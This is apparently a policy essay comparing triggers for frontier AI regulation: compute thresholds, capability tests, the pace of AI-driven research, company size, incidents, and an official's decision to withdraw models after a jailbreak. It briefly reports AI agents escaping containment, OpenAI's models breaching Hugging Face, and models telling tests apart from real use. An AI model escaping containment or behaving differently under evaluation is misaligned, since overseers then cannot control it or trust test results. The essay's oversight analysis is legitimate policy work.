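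When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's recent gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Epoch AI's public index fits the lower figure. The highest score on the index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 174 in November 2026, about 19 points a year, which is 1.4 times the trend for reasoning models.

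METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

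Counting unreleased models changes the shape of the trend as well as its slope. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could describe Claude Mythos as a single step in an otherwise unchanged trend. With the newer internal models included, the data look like a lasting change of pace. Regulators could expect warning times to return to their old length after a single step, but not after a lasting increase in pace. They can't tell from public data alone which of the two has happened, at least not at the time.

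Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Cotra notes that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI. Those reasons might make the case stronger than it looks in public, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

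### Met by expectation

Three months earlier, Anthropic had come close to declaring the threshold met. The public version of its August Risk Report described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

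In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The answer depended on judgement because the estimate was close to the threshold and had a wide margin of error.

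Anthropic then filed documents for its stock market listing and revised them twice in just over two weeks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the three versions:

- On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
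- On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

Anthropic explicitly did not base the decision on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the report's statement was about a single model, while the decision was about where the company's research is going.

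An observed trigger applies once measurements show that progress has sped up, and an expected trigger applies once someone makes a well-founded forecast that it will. Either is enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, so a measured speedup counts even if forecasts are reassuring.

The weakness of an observed trigger is delay. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year, and each model's score is typically about three points above or below the trend. The gain between two models is then uncertain by about four points. If the pace doubles, models gain 7 points in the next three months instead of 3.5, a difference that could easily be chance. After a year they have gained 28 points instead of 14, which is hard to miss, but that is already two years of progress at the old rate.

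An expected trigger can apply before the acceleration shows up in released models, because a company can see earlier signs in how much of the research AI is doing, how unreleased models score, and what its staff predict for the next model. Only an expected trigger leaves time to prepare for a jump that the developer can foresee. Neither kind of trigger helps if nobody foresees the jump, and the only protection left is to test the finished model before anyone uses it.

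Anthropic's version also deliberately leaves out some jumps. DeepSeek's R1 gained about a year of progress over V3 in less than four weeks, but the gain came from a new training method that people devised. Such a jump would not meet the threshold unless AI had plausibly done much of the research behind it. This makes sense for a rule about feedback loops, but it means a pace-based trigger can't replace a test for dangerous abilities.

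Triggers based on expected acceleration cause more false alarms, and how much that matters depends on what the triggers require. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, more thorough checks of its models' behaviour, and an "eyes on everything" system, which logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats. If the acceleration never comes, the company has lost some money and effort. A forecast is a much weaker basis for stopping research altogether than for taking measures like these.

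None of these plans requires Anthropic to slow down. Its later pause in the general release of new advanced models doesn't necessarily slow the feedback loop either, because a company can keep using an unreleased model in its own research.

### The difficulty of measuring pace

Measuring capability once is hard, and measuring how fast it improves requires doing so repeatedly on the same scale. Establishing what caused a speed-up is harder still, and Anthropic's threshold depends on the causes. Researchers have tried several shortcuts.

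One way to measure how much AI speeds up research is to ask the staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR studies had also shown that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

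Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that Anthropic define exactly which kind of acceleration it means, and ideally that an outside party survey or interview the staff. Using an outside party would remove some of the company's influence over the result, but employees could still misjudge their own speed.

Counting output avoids relying on opinions, but output can grow faster than research does. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. That would mean eight times as much research only if each project still needed the same amount of code, and researchers may now write more for each project because code takes less effort to produce. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes from several economic models that coding agents have more than doubled what each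 researcher gets done, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

Controlled trials would be more convincing, but they are becoming harder to run. They compare how long developers take on similar tasks with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers in its study were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the trial is likely to understate AI's effect. This bias grows as AI becomes more useful, which is also when regulators will need the measurement.

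All these methods also depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic invited METR in, chose what to show and decided what the public could read. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings consistent with what OpenAI has reported about its own research, but OpenAI's own reports are not an outside check. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. A law could require access, but governments would also need people who can interpret what they find. The think tank IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, and wants the center to write guidelines for managing rapid improvement.

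Forecasts can also be disputed. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected progress to speed up substantially. If informed people can be this far off within a year, a regulator can't easily prove that a company's forecast is unreasonable. A developer that wanted to avoid an expected trigger could choose a low forecast and defend it in good faith.

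Anthropic did the opposite, but the public can't check its reasoning. As Zinner points out, the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR's list of redacted material includes forecasts for future models. A law whose trigger depends on forecasts should at least require developers to record them with an outside body in advance. Officials could then compare the forecasts with what happened and give less weight to forecasts from a company that had repeatedly guessed too low.

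### Caps and waiting periods

A rule can also limit the pace of AI research instead of reacting to it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September, while METR was at Anthropic, Amodei urged the whole industry to slow the improvement of its models. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic was speeding up. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, which is the usual argument for a legal limit.

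In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include letting the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The governor's office describes this as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". A strict reading would exclude the acceleration METR found, because people at Anthropic still direct the research. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for the same gap. A cap that applies only at full automation could come after most of the acceleration it was meant to prevent. The recommendations also include transparency about automated AI research, which could cover the earlier stages.

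The Becker and Bonta bill of December 2026 makes the idea of a cap more specific by combining caps on the share of compute, a waiting period before internal use of a new model, and quarterly adjustment. At the federal level, the revised FRONTIER Act includes a risk category for self-improvement. This draws attention to the danger, but officials still need some measure to decide when it has become serious.

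In Cotra's simple model, a cap on compute would need frequent adjustment. If AI had raised the output of research labour ninefold, officials would have to cut the compute for experiments to a ninth to return algorithmic progress to its old pace. If AI then doubled that output every six months, they would have to cut compute by another 29% each quarter to hold that pace. A cap set at a fixed share of compute would soon allow much faster progress than its drafters intended, just as a fixed training threshold becomes too loose when algorithms improve. To adjust the cap correctly, officials would have to measure how much AI was speeding up research, and they would face the same problems with surveys and trials.

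A waiting period needs less information. In the earlier example, each doubling took 20% less time than the last, which gave ten doublings in under 18 months. Suppose each doubling requires a new model, and a company has to wait one month before using it in its research. The first doubling then takes five months and the next 4.2. After 18 months there have been four doublings instead of ten, a 16-fold rise instead of a thousandfold one.

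The wait also prevents the measure from reaching infinity in finite time, because each doubling must take at least a month. An eightfold gap between warning and danger is three doublings, so crossing it would take at least three months and a quarterly review would always fall within that time. Officials wouldn't need to know how fast research was going or agree on a forecast. If a new model turned out to be a jump in capability, they would also have a month to test it before it helped build the next one.

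The example assumes that research stops during the wait. In practice, the previous model would keep working, so the effect would be smaller. A company might also replace large new models with a series of small updates, each too minor to count as a new model. Lawmakers would then have to define how much change makes a model new. R1 would not have counted as new under the EU's threshold, which is one-third of the original model's compute.

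## Triggers that rest on the company, an incident or an official's decision

A waiting period for new models works only if lawmakers can define a new model, which is hard because developers constantly retrain, update and combine their models. Lawmakers can more easily base a trigger on which company made the model, on an incident, or on an official's decision to order a stop. These triggers don't measure the model, so they avoid the difficulties of counting FLOP and interpreting test results. But how well they work still depends on whether capabilities grow smoothly or jump.

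### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models. Their sample trigger applies to any developer that spent over $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

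One argument for a trigger based on a company's AI research spending is that training compute is getting harder to define. Legislators would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether running a model that keeps learning after release counts as training. A covered model might also discover a far more efficient design, raising the question of whether a small model built on that design is covered too. These questions can be answered, but states may answer them differently and companies can exploit the answers. A spending total avoids them, though a large technology company would still have to work out which of its costs count as AI research.

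Some risks don't belong to any one model. A thief may steal an algorithm, or an employee may sabotage a company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data, used alongside a weaker model that has it. The weaker model could fall below every threshold and still supply the missing data.

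Some proponents of company-based triggers compare AI developers to banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Financial regulators supervise many companies as whole institutions because one failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky.

A company trigger also removes one reason for developers to avoid testing for dangerous abilities, because the law covers them whatever the tests find. If a law applies only to models with such abilities, a test that finds one can bring the developer under the law.

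### What a company trigger assumes

A sudden jump in capability at a covered company doesn't affect whether the law applies. This is partly an advantage, because the company already has legal duties when the jump happens. But the jump triggers no new duties, so the existing ones have to cover it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered developers regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find. Between reports, a developer might also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially. This rule would probably have covered a change like the one from DeepSeek's V3 to R1, however little compute it used. It works less well for an unexpected gain, because the developer may not have made any decision that it had to disclose. With quarterly reports, officials might not hear of such a gain for three months.

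The more serious weakness is that a spending threshold could miss a jump at a small company. It relies on dangerous abilities appearing first at the companies that spend most, which was a reasonable assumption while progress came mainly from larger training runs. Caputo points out that scaling concentrated frontier AI in companies that could obtain huge amounts of compute and energy, which also made them easy for regulators to find. A new method might not need so much money. At the 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler used, the compute for R1, including the compute for V3, would have cost about $3 million. Staff, experiments and failed runs cost much more, but a company could pay for all of them and stay far below $1 billion.

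If abilities spread gradually from large developers to small ones, officials can at least learn what is coming from the large developers' reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may be inadequate once dangerous abilities spread widely. They admit they have no very good answer, but recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. It is harder to prepare if a small company gets an ability first, because officials would have no earlier report from a large developer.

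Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. This is less worrying, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt by one of them would be easy to notice.

### Revenue, spending and rank

In California's SB 53, the $500 million revenue test only decides which developers above the compute threshold have the heavier duties. Even a company that exceeds $500 million in revenue is outside the law if it matches frontier capabilities with training runs below the compute threshold.

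Revenue is also a late signal. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything, and under SB 53 it would have only the lighter duties. Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose sales pass $500 million in February isn't a large developer until the following January. At the tenfold annual growth assumed earlier, effective compute at the frontier grows about eightfold in those eleven months. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger applies sooner because it includes planned spending.

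Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, would cover developers that in the past year spent at least $100 million on compute for foundation models and at least $5 million on a single model. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million pays for about fourteen training runs of 10^25 FLOP, so a company could qualify without any run approaching California's threshold of 10^26. This design fits a developer that advances the frontier with smaller runs, as Anthropic did. The bill would still miss a small company with a breakthrough, and as chips get cheaper, the same spending buys more compute.

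Another option is to regulate developers by rank. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose stricter outside audits for the companies closest to the state of the art than for other frontier developers. They define frontier systems as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities may stop covering competitors when one company leaps ahead. Measuring the gap in time avoids this, because a competitor that matched last week's best model is only a week behind and stays covered. But any rule that compares models with the best one eventually stops covering models that are still dangerous. A model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview could be more than a year behind the best by the middle of 2027, and it would still be able to write the same exploits.

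### Waiting for an incident

An incident trigger imposes duties after harm or a near miss. A company may have to report the event, let investigators in or stop using a model. Nobody has to predict when an ability will appear or write a test for it beforehand, so the trigger can cover dangers nobody thought of.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a reporting system for harmful events because even well-designed safety rules can't prevent all of them. Reports may show whether an existing agency can already deal with a problem or needs new powers. Brundage and colleagues would let serious incidents trigger new audits, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

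All of this depends on small harms coming before large ones. Suppose attackers use a model to attempt a catastrophic attack, one attempt after another, until one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and officials learn of a failed attempt with probability q, then the chance that they get a warning before the first success is

(1 − p) × q / (p + (1 − p) × q)

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a warning if officials learn of every failure | Chance of a warning if they learn of one failure in five |
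|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% |

When ability grows gradually, attackers start with unreliable models and leave evidence of their failures, so better reporting helps a great deal. It helps very little if the first useful model succeeds 90% of the time, because the first attempt will probably cause a disaster. These figures are rough because real attackers may learn from their failures or give up.

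Governments are often slow to respond even when a warning comes. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform of banking after the 2008 financial crisis, in July 2010, after unemployment had already peaked at 10%. Unlike a recession, the loss of control over an AI system may be irreversible.

Incident triggers depend on warnings that come before a catastrophe, such as last summer's breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. But that case showed that a law requiring reports only of severe harm can miss such warnings. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued after the recent failures to contain AI agents that voluntary reporting had proved insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate and a government able to respond, all in place before the next major incident. Bommasani and colleagues also say that policymakers should use modelling, simulations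 and adversarial testing as well as observed harm.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A discretionary trigger is an official's decision that a particular model needs action. The United States tried such a trigger in June 2026, shortly after adopting a policy that was supposed to be voluntary.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing.

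On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, but that Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later the Commerce Department put both under export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. The letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

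The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports David Sacks's claim that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He also reports Anthropic's response that the method exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a broader reason that an official gave Axios: the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were hardened, possibly within weeks.

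On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available to the public again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce. The Commerce Secretary reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

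### Speed and its price

The letter took effect within hours, while any new definition of a frontier model that California's first review recommends would probably not apply until 2028. An official can also respond to a danger that no statute describes, and without a fixed threshold, a company can't design a model to stay just below it. Even the NSA's classified tests have an advantage over public benchmarks, because developers can't train on the questions.

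A quick response matters most if a model's capabilities have jumped. Officials can then see a large difference between the new model and everything already available, and can justify treating it differently. If capabilities grow gradually, each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, so any point at which an official steps in looks arbitrary.

The evidence against Fable looks more like the gradual case. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and a small jailbreak might have led to a worse one, so a short pause to investigate was defensible. But the published evidence doesn't show that the jailbreak gave attackers anything new, so the jailbreak is a weak reason for withdrawing a product from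 every customer.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used a power to impose an export licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law didn't cover it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter required a licence for the models themselves, not for particular dangerous outputs.

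The order affected American users only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. A company that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model. The same order would have done little to restrict a model that people had already downloaded.

OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, on the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI released the model broadly only after officials approved it in July. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which calls the result an involuntary preapproval system. By August, ARI (2026) was describing the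 administration as regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. In an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer can tell in advance whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but if the threshold is secret, it may not know whether officials will object until it has paid to train the model.

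An unpublished framework also makes favouritism hard for outsiders to detect. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, warns that an administration could give early access to one political party or hold back a competitor of a company it favours. No published evidence shows that either has happened.

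Even so, Conner doesn't want to abolish the power. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and suggests that Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily. Conner would require public disclosure and court review, and perhaps let Congress overturn the decision. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

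A time limit would suit this power because open-weight models are only months behind in cybersecurity. A block of a few weeks can give defenders time to repair their systems. After a year, attackers could probably download an equivalent model, and the block would mainly keep the original from defenders.

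## Choosing a trigger when the shape of progress is uncertain

Temporarily blocking a dangerous model helps defenders only if officials find the model in time, so a power to stop models needs to be combined with other triggers. Lawmakers have to choose these triggers without knowing how capabilities will grow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

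### How each kind of trigger fails

The table compares six kinds of trigger under three conditions. Ability may grow gradually with training compute, or it may jump at a particular amount. In either case, the compute needed for a given ability may also fall as methods improve.

| Trigger | Ability grows gradually | Ability jumps at some amount of compute | The compute needed drifts down |
|---|---|---|---|
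| Training compute | It treats similar models differently, because danger rises evenly across the threshold. | It exempts dangerous models if the jump lies below the threshold, because nobody has to examine them. | It misses more models each year, because developers reach the same ability with less compute. |
| Tests of capability | Crossings stay in dispute for months, because results near the threshold are ambiguous. | The alarm comes too late, because one new model can use up the whole safety buffer. | It misses cheap models, because their developers may not run the tests. |
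| Pace of AI research | It never applies, because models can become dangerous at a constant pace. | It misses the jump, because a single model doesn't show a lasting change of pace. | It misses the spread of old abilities to cheaper models, because it tracks the frontier. |
| Size of the company | Duties don't grow with the danger, because the company's status stays the same. | The jump brings no new duties, because the law looks only at the company. | It misses small companies, because they can now afford dangerous models. |
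| An incident | Some harm comes first, because the trigger needs it as a warning. | The first warning may be a disaster, because the first capable model may succeed at once. | Reports become patchy, because more companies run capable models and fewer watch for misuse. |
| An official's decision | The choice of model looks arbitrary, because each is only slightly more dangerous than the last. | The decision comes after the jump, because officials have nothing to see before it. | Officials overlook cheap models, because they watch the leading companies. |

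Drift causes much the same failure in every row, as the danger spreads to models and companies that nobody is watching. The failures under a jump differ more. A compute threshold may be set at the wrong level, while a capability test may be run at the wrong time. These are separate mistakes, so each trigger can catch models that the other misses.

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose a quantity that matches a rule's purpose, such as test results for a rule against misuse. They also suggest considering how early anyone can know the quantity and whether outsiders can check it. They think an earlier AI rule in New York showed that a rule may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. They advise against ordinary measures of company size, because a small company like DeepSeek can build an influential model. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) prefers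 compute thresholds for now, provided that lawmakers combine them with other measures.

### A jump at an unknown place

In the two-curve model, a compute threshold works best if ability jumps at a known amount of compute. The hardest case is a jump at an unknown amount, because a threshold set slightly too high exempts models that nearly always succeed, and weaker models show no sign of the jump beforehand.

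Nobody knows where to set a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would prohibit models above a training compute limit. Those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

Suppose that a dangerous ability appears abruptly somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, and that every point in the range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. For a threshold at 10^x FLOP within that range,

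chance that the jump lies below the threshold = (x − 25) / 2

A threshold at 10^26 FLOP therefore has a 50% chance of leaving dangerous models uncovered. The chance is 25% at 10^25.5 and zero at 10^25, but the lowest threshold also covers every harmless model between 10^25 FLOP and the jump.

Lowering the threshold helps more if ability jumps than if it grows gradually. Suppose the midpoint of the two curves from the first section is uncertain over the same range. With a threshold at 10^26, the most capable exempt model succeeds half the time on average, whichever curve is right. With a threshold at 10^25, its average success rate falls to under 2% on the steep curve but only to about 15% on the gradual one.

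### The price of a lower threshold

By the forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, moving the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would cover 84 more models by the end of 2028. Let c be the cost of covering one model, and M the harm that covering them would prevent if the jump lies below 10^26. The lower threshold is worth its price if

84 × c < 0.5 × M

which means that M has to be more than 168 times c. If M is close to 168 times c, a threshold of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP does slightly better than either, assuming that the number of models falls steadily between the two.

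David Sacks objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In these terms, he is claiming that c is high and that the number of models above it will grow. He is right about the growth. About 30 public models were above that threshold in April 2025, and the 90% range for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306.

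The value of c depends on the duties. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* cites an official Californian estimate for a different duty, the risk assessment required by the state's privacy law. The assessment would take an ordinary business 120 hours in the first year at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. The table uses this figure as the cost of a short report and adds two invented figures for heavier duties. The last column shows how likely the missed models would have to be to cause a preventable disaster costing $1 billion, given that the jump lies below 10^26.

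| Cost per model | Cost for 84 more models | Chance of disaster at which the lower threshold breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $6,768 | $0.6 million | 0.1% |
| $500,000 | $42 million | 8% |
| $5 million | $420 million | 84% |

Even a small chance of disaster justifies the lower threshold if crossing it triggers only a short report. If crossing it triggers a $5 million programme of tests and safeguards, the case for the lower threshold depends on the possible disaster being much worse. For example, a preventable loss of $100 billion would reduce the required chance in the last row to 0.8%.

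Heavy duties also burden the smallest developers most. At the 2024 rental price used earlier, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so a short report adds 0.1% to the cost and the $5 million programme adds over 70%. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, *SB 53 FAQs* gives expert estimates in the high tens of millions of dollars, so the same programme adds 5% to 7%. Sacks's objection is therefore weak if a low threshold triggers only reporting, but strong if it triggers every duty.

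Financial regulators also have to decide when to act. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) treats the risk score at which officials act on a transaction as a policy choice. The best threshold depends on how the scores are distributed, how common crime is, and how harmful false alarms are compared with misses. Any of these can change, so a fixed threshold can become unsuitable even while the software still ranks transactions well. A fixed compute threshold for AI can become unsuitable in the same way.

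### Cheap duties for many models, expensive ones for few

These costs favour a cheap, wide filter followed by tests, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Suppose tests of finished models catch 90% of dangerous ones. If the filter is at 10^25 FLOP, the chance of missing the dangerous ability is 10%, wherever in the range the jump lies. If the filter is at 10^26, there is a 50% chance that the jump lies below it and the model is never tested. The tests also miss a tenth of the remaining cases, which brings the total chance of a miss to 55%. Tests that caught only half of the dangerous models would do as well with the lower filter as perfect tests would with the higher one.

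The nine-in-ten figure may be optimistic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and test results don't reliably predict real-world risk. The report describes layers of safeguards as more robust than any single one, though it recommends no particular policy. Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, one for general capability and others for specific risks, and meeting any one would be enough to qualify a model for an audit. A biology model with poor general scores could therefore still qualify. Each extra threshold also brings in more harmless models, so Brundage and colleagues would consider letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions.

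Obligations can also rise in steps. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* require licensing or monitoring above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit training above 10^27. In the example, the jump is certain to happen in the monitored range, so officials would at least know about the first dangerous model. Steps also suit gradual growth, because most risks vary continuously, while a single threshold imposes all the obligations at once.

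Steps can fail if a model gains a dangerous ability just above the lowest one, where duties are light. The lowest step therefore has to include a test for the most dangerous abilities, and any model that shows one of them has to move to the top step, whatever its compute. Without that rule, both thresholds depend on compute alone and can miss a dangerous model for the same reason.

Tests during training can find a jump before the model is finished. A 90-day run that uses compute at a constant rate and ends at 10^27 FLOP passes 10^25 on the first day and 10^26 on the ninth. If the developer tests at 10^25 and at every doubling after that, four of the seven tests during the run fall within the first eight days, so those four have to be quick and automatic. The later tests are further apart, which leaves more time for each. By the ninth week, compute grows only about 13% a week, so weekly tests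 are frequent enough to follow even the steep curve.

A partly trained model has not yet gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning, so passing a test midway through training does not remove the need for a test at the end. But a worrying result during training lets the developer tighten security or stop before the model is complete. Testing during training is most useful for runs much larger than any before them, where officials know least about which capabilities will appear.

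A trigger based on expected capability can start precautions even earlier. Before a run begins, the developer can report how much compute it plans to use and what it expects the model to do, and secure its systems accordingly. However, the best method for forecasting an ability that no model yet shows worked only up to about four times the compute of existing models, and the range in the example is a hundredfold. A worrying forecast is a good reason to add protection, but developers should still test the finished model whatever the forecast.

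Clean test results also narrow where the jump could be. If developers have tested models up to 10^26 FLOP and none has the ability, then in this simple example the jump lies higher, and officials can raise the filter to 10^26 without adding risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends using tests this way to recalibrate a compute threshold over time. A filter that starts at 10^26 can't produce this evidence, because nobody has to test the models below it.

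Officials should raise the compute filter cautiously. Two training runs of the same size can produce models with different abilities by chance, so officials need clean test results from several models at each size. Old results also become less informative as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, clean results up to 10^26 FLOP last year support a filter of only about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP now.

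### The cost of delay

The next table shows how much algorithmic progress changes what a fixed compute threshold represents while lawmakers wait. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the usual pace of that progress at a doubling every 16 months, slower than the two rates used earlier.

| Delay | Efficiency doubles every 16 months | Efficiency doubles every 9 months | Efficiency triples every year |
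|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 12 months | 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 3-fold |
| 18 months | 2.2-fold | 4-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 24 months | 2.8-fold | 6.3-fold | 9-fold |
| 30 months | 3.7-fold | 10-fold | 16-fold |

If efficiency triples each year, an 18-month delay changes what a threshold represents by a factor of about five. California's first review is close to the 18-month row, with 19 months between its comment deadline and the likely start of a new definition in January 2028. A discovery made just after the deadline may have to wait another year for the next review, making the total delay about as long as the one in the last row. The Reason Foundation piece, which otherwise favours California's narrow law, points out that a fixed threshold then misses efficient new models while still covering old, inefficient ones.

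Lawmakers can allow for delays in updating a threshold by setting it lower at the start. To keep the threshold from ever falling behind a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, a state with a 30-month delay would have to start at about 6 × 10^24. If an agency could review and change the threshold within six months, it could start at about 5.8 × 10^25 and cover far fewer models. Fast updating therefore spares small developers and also catches more dangerous models. LawAI considers it a central aim of any definition that it can be updated quickly, regularly and easily, because every threshold becomes obsolete.

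The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU's law by delegated act, without a full vote of Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* explains. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. The California Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition as far as the state act's purposes allow, so a badly chosen federal threshold could spread to the state.

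An automatic formula would remove the wait, but it has to move the threshold in the right direction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as meant to rise over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. The threshold could rise automatically if the rule covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35, which would make staffing easy to plan.

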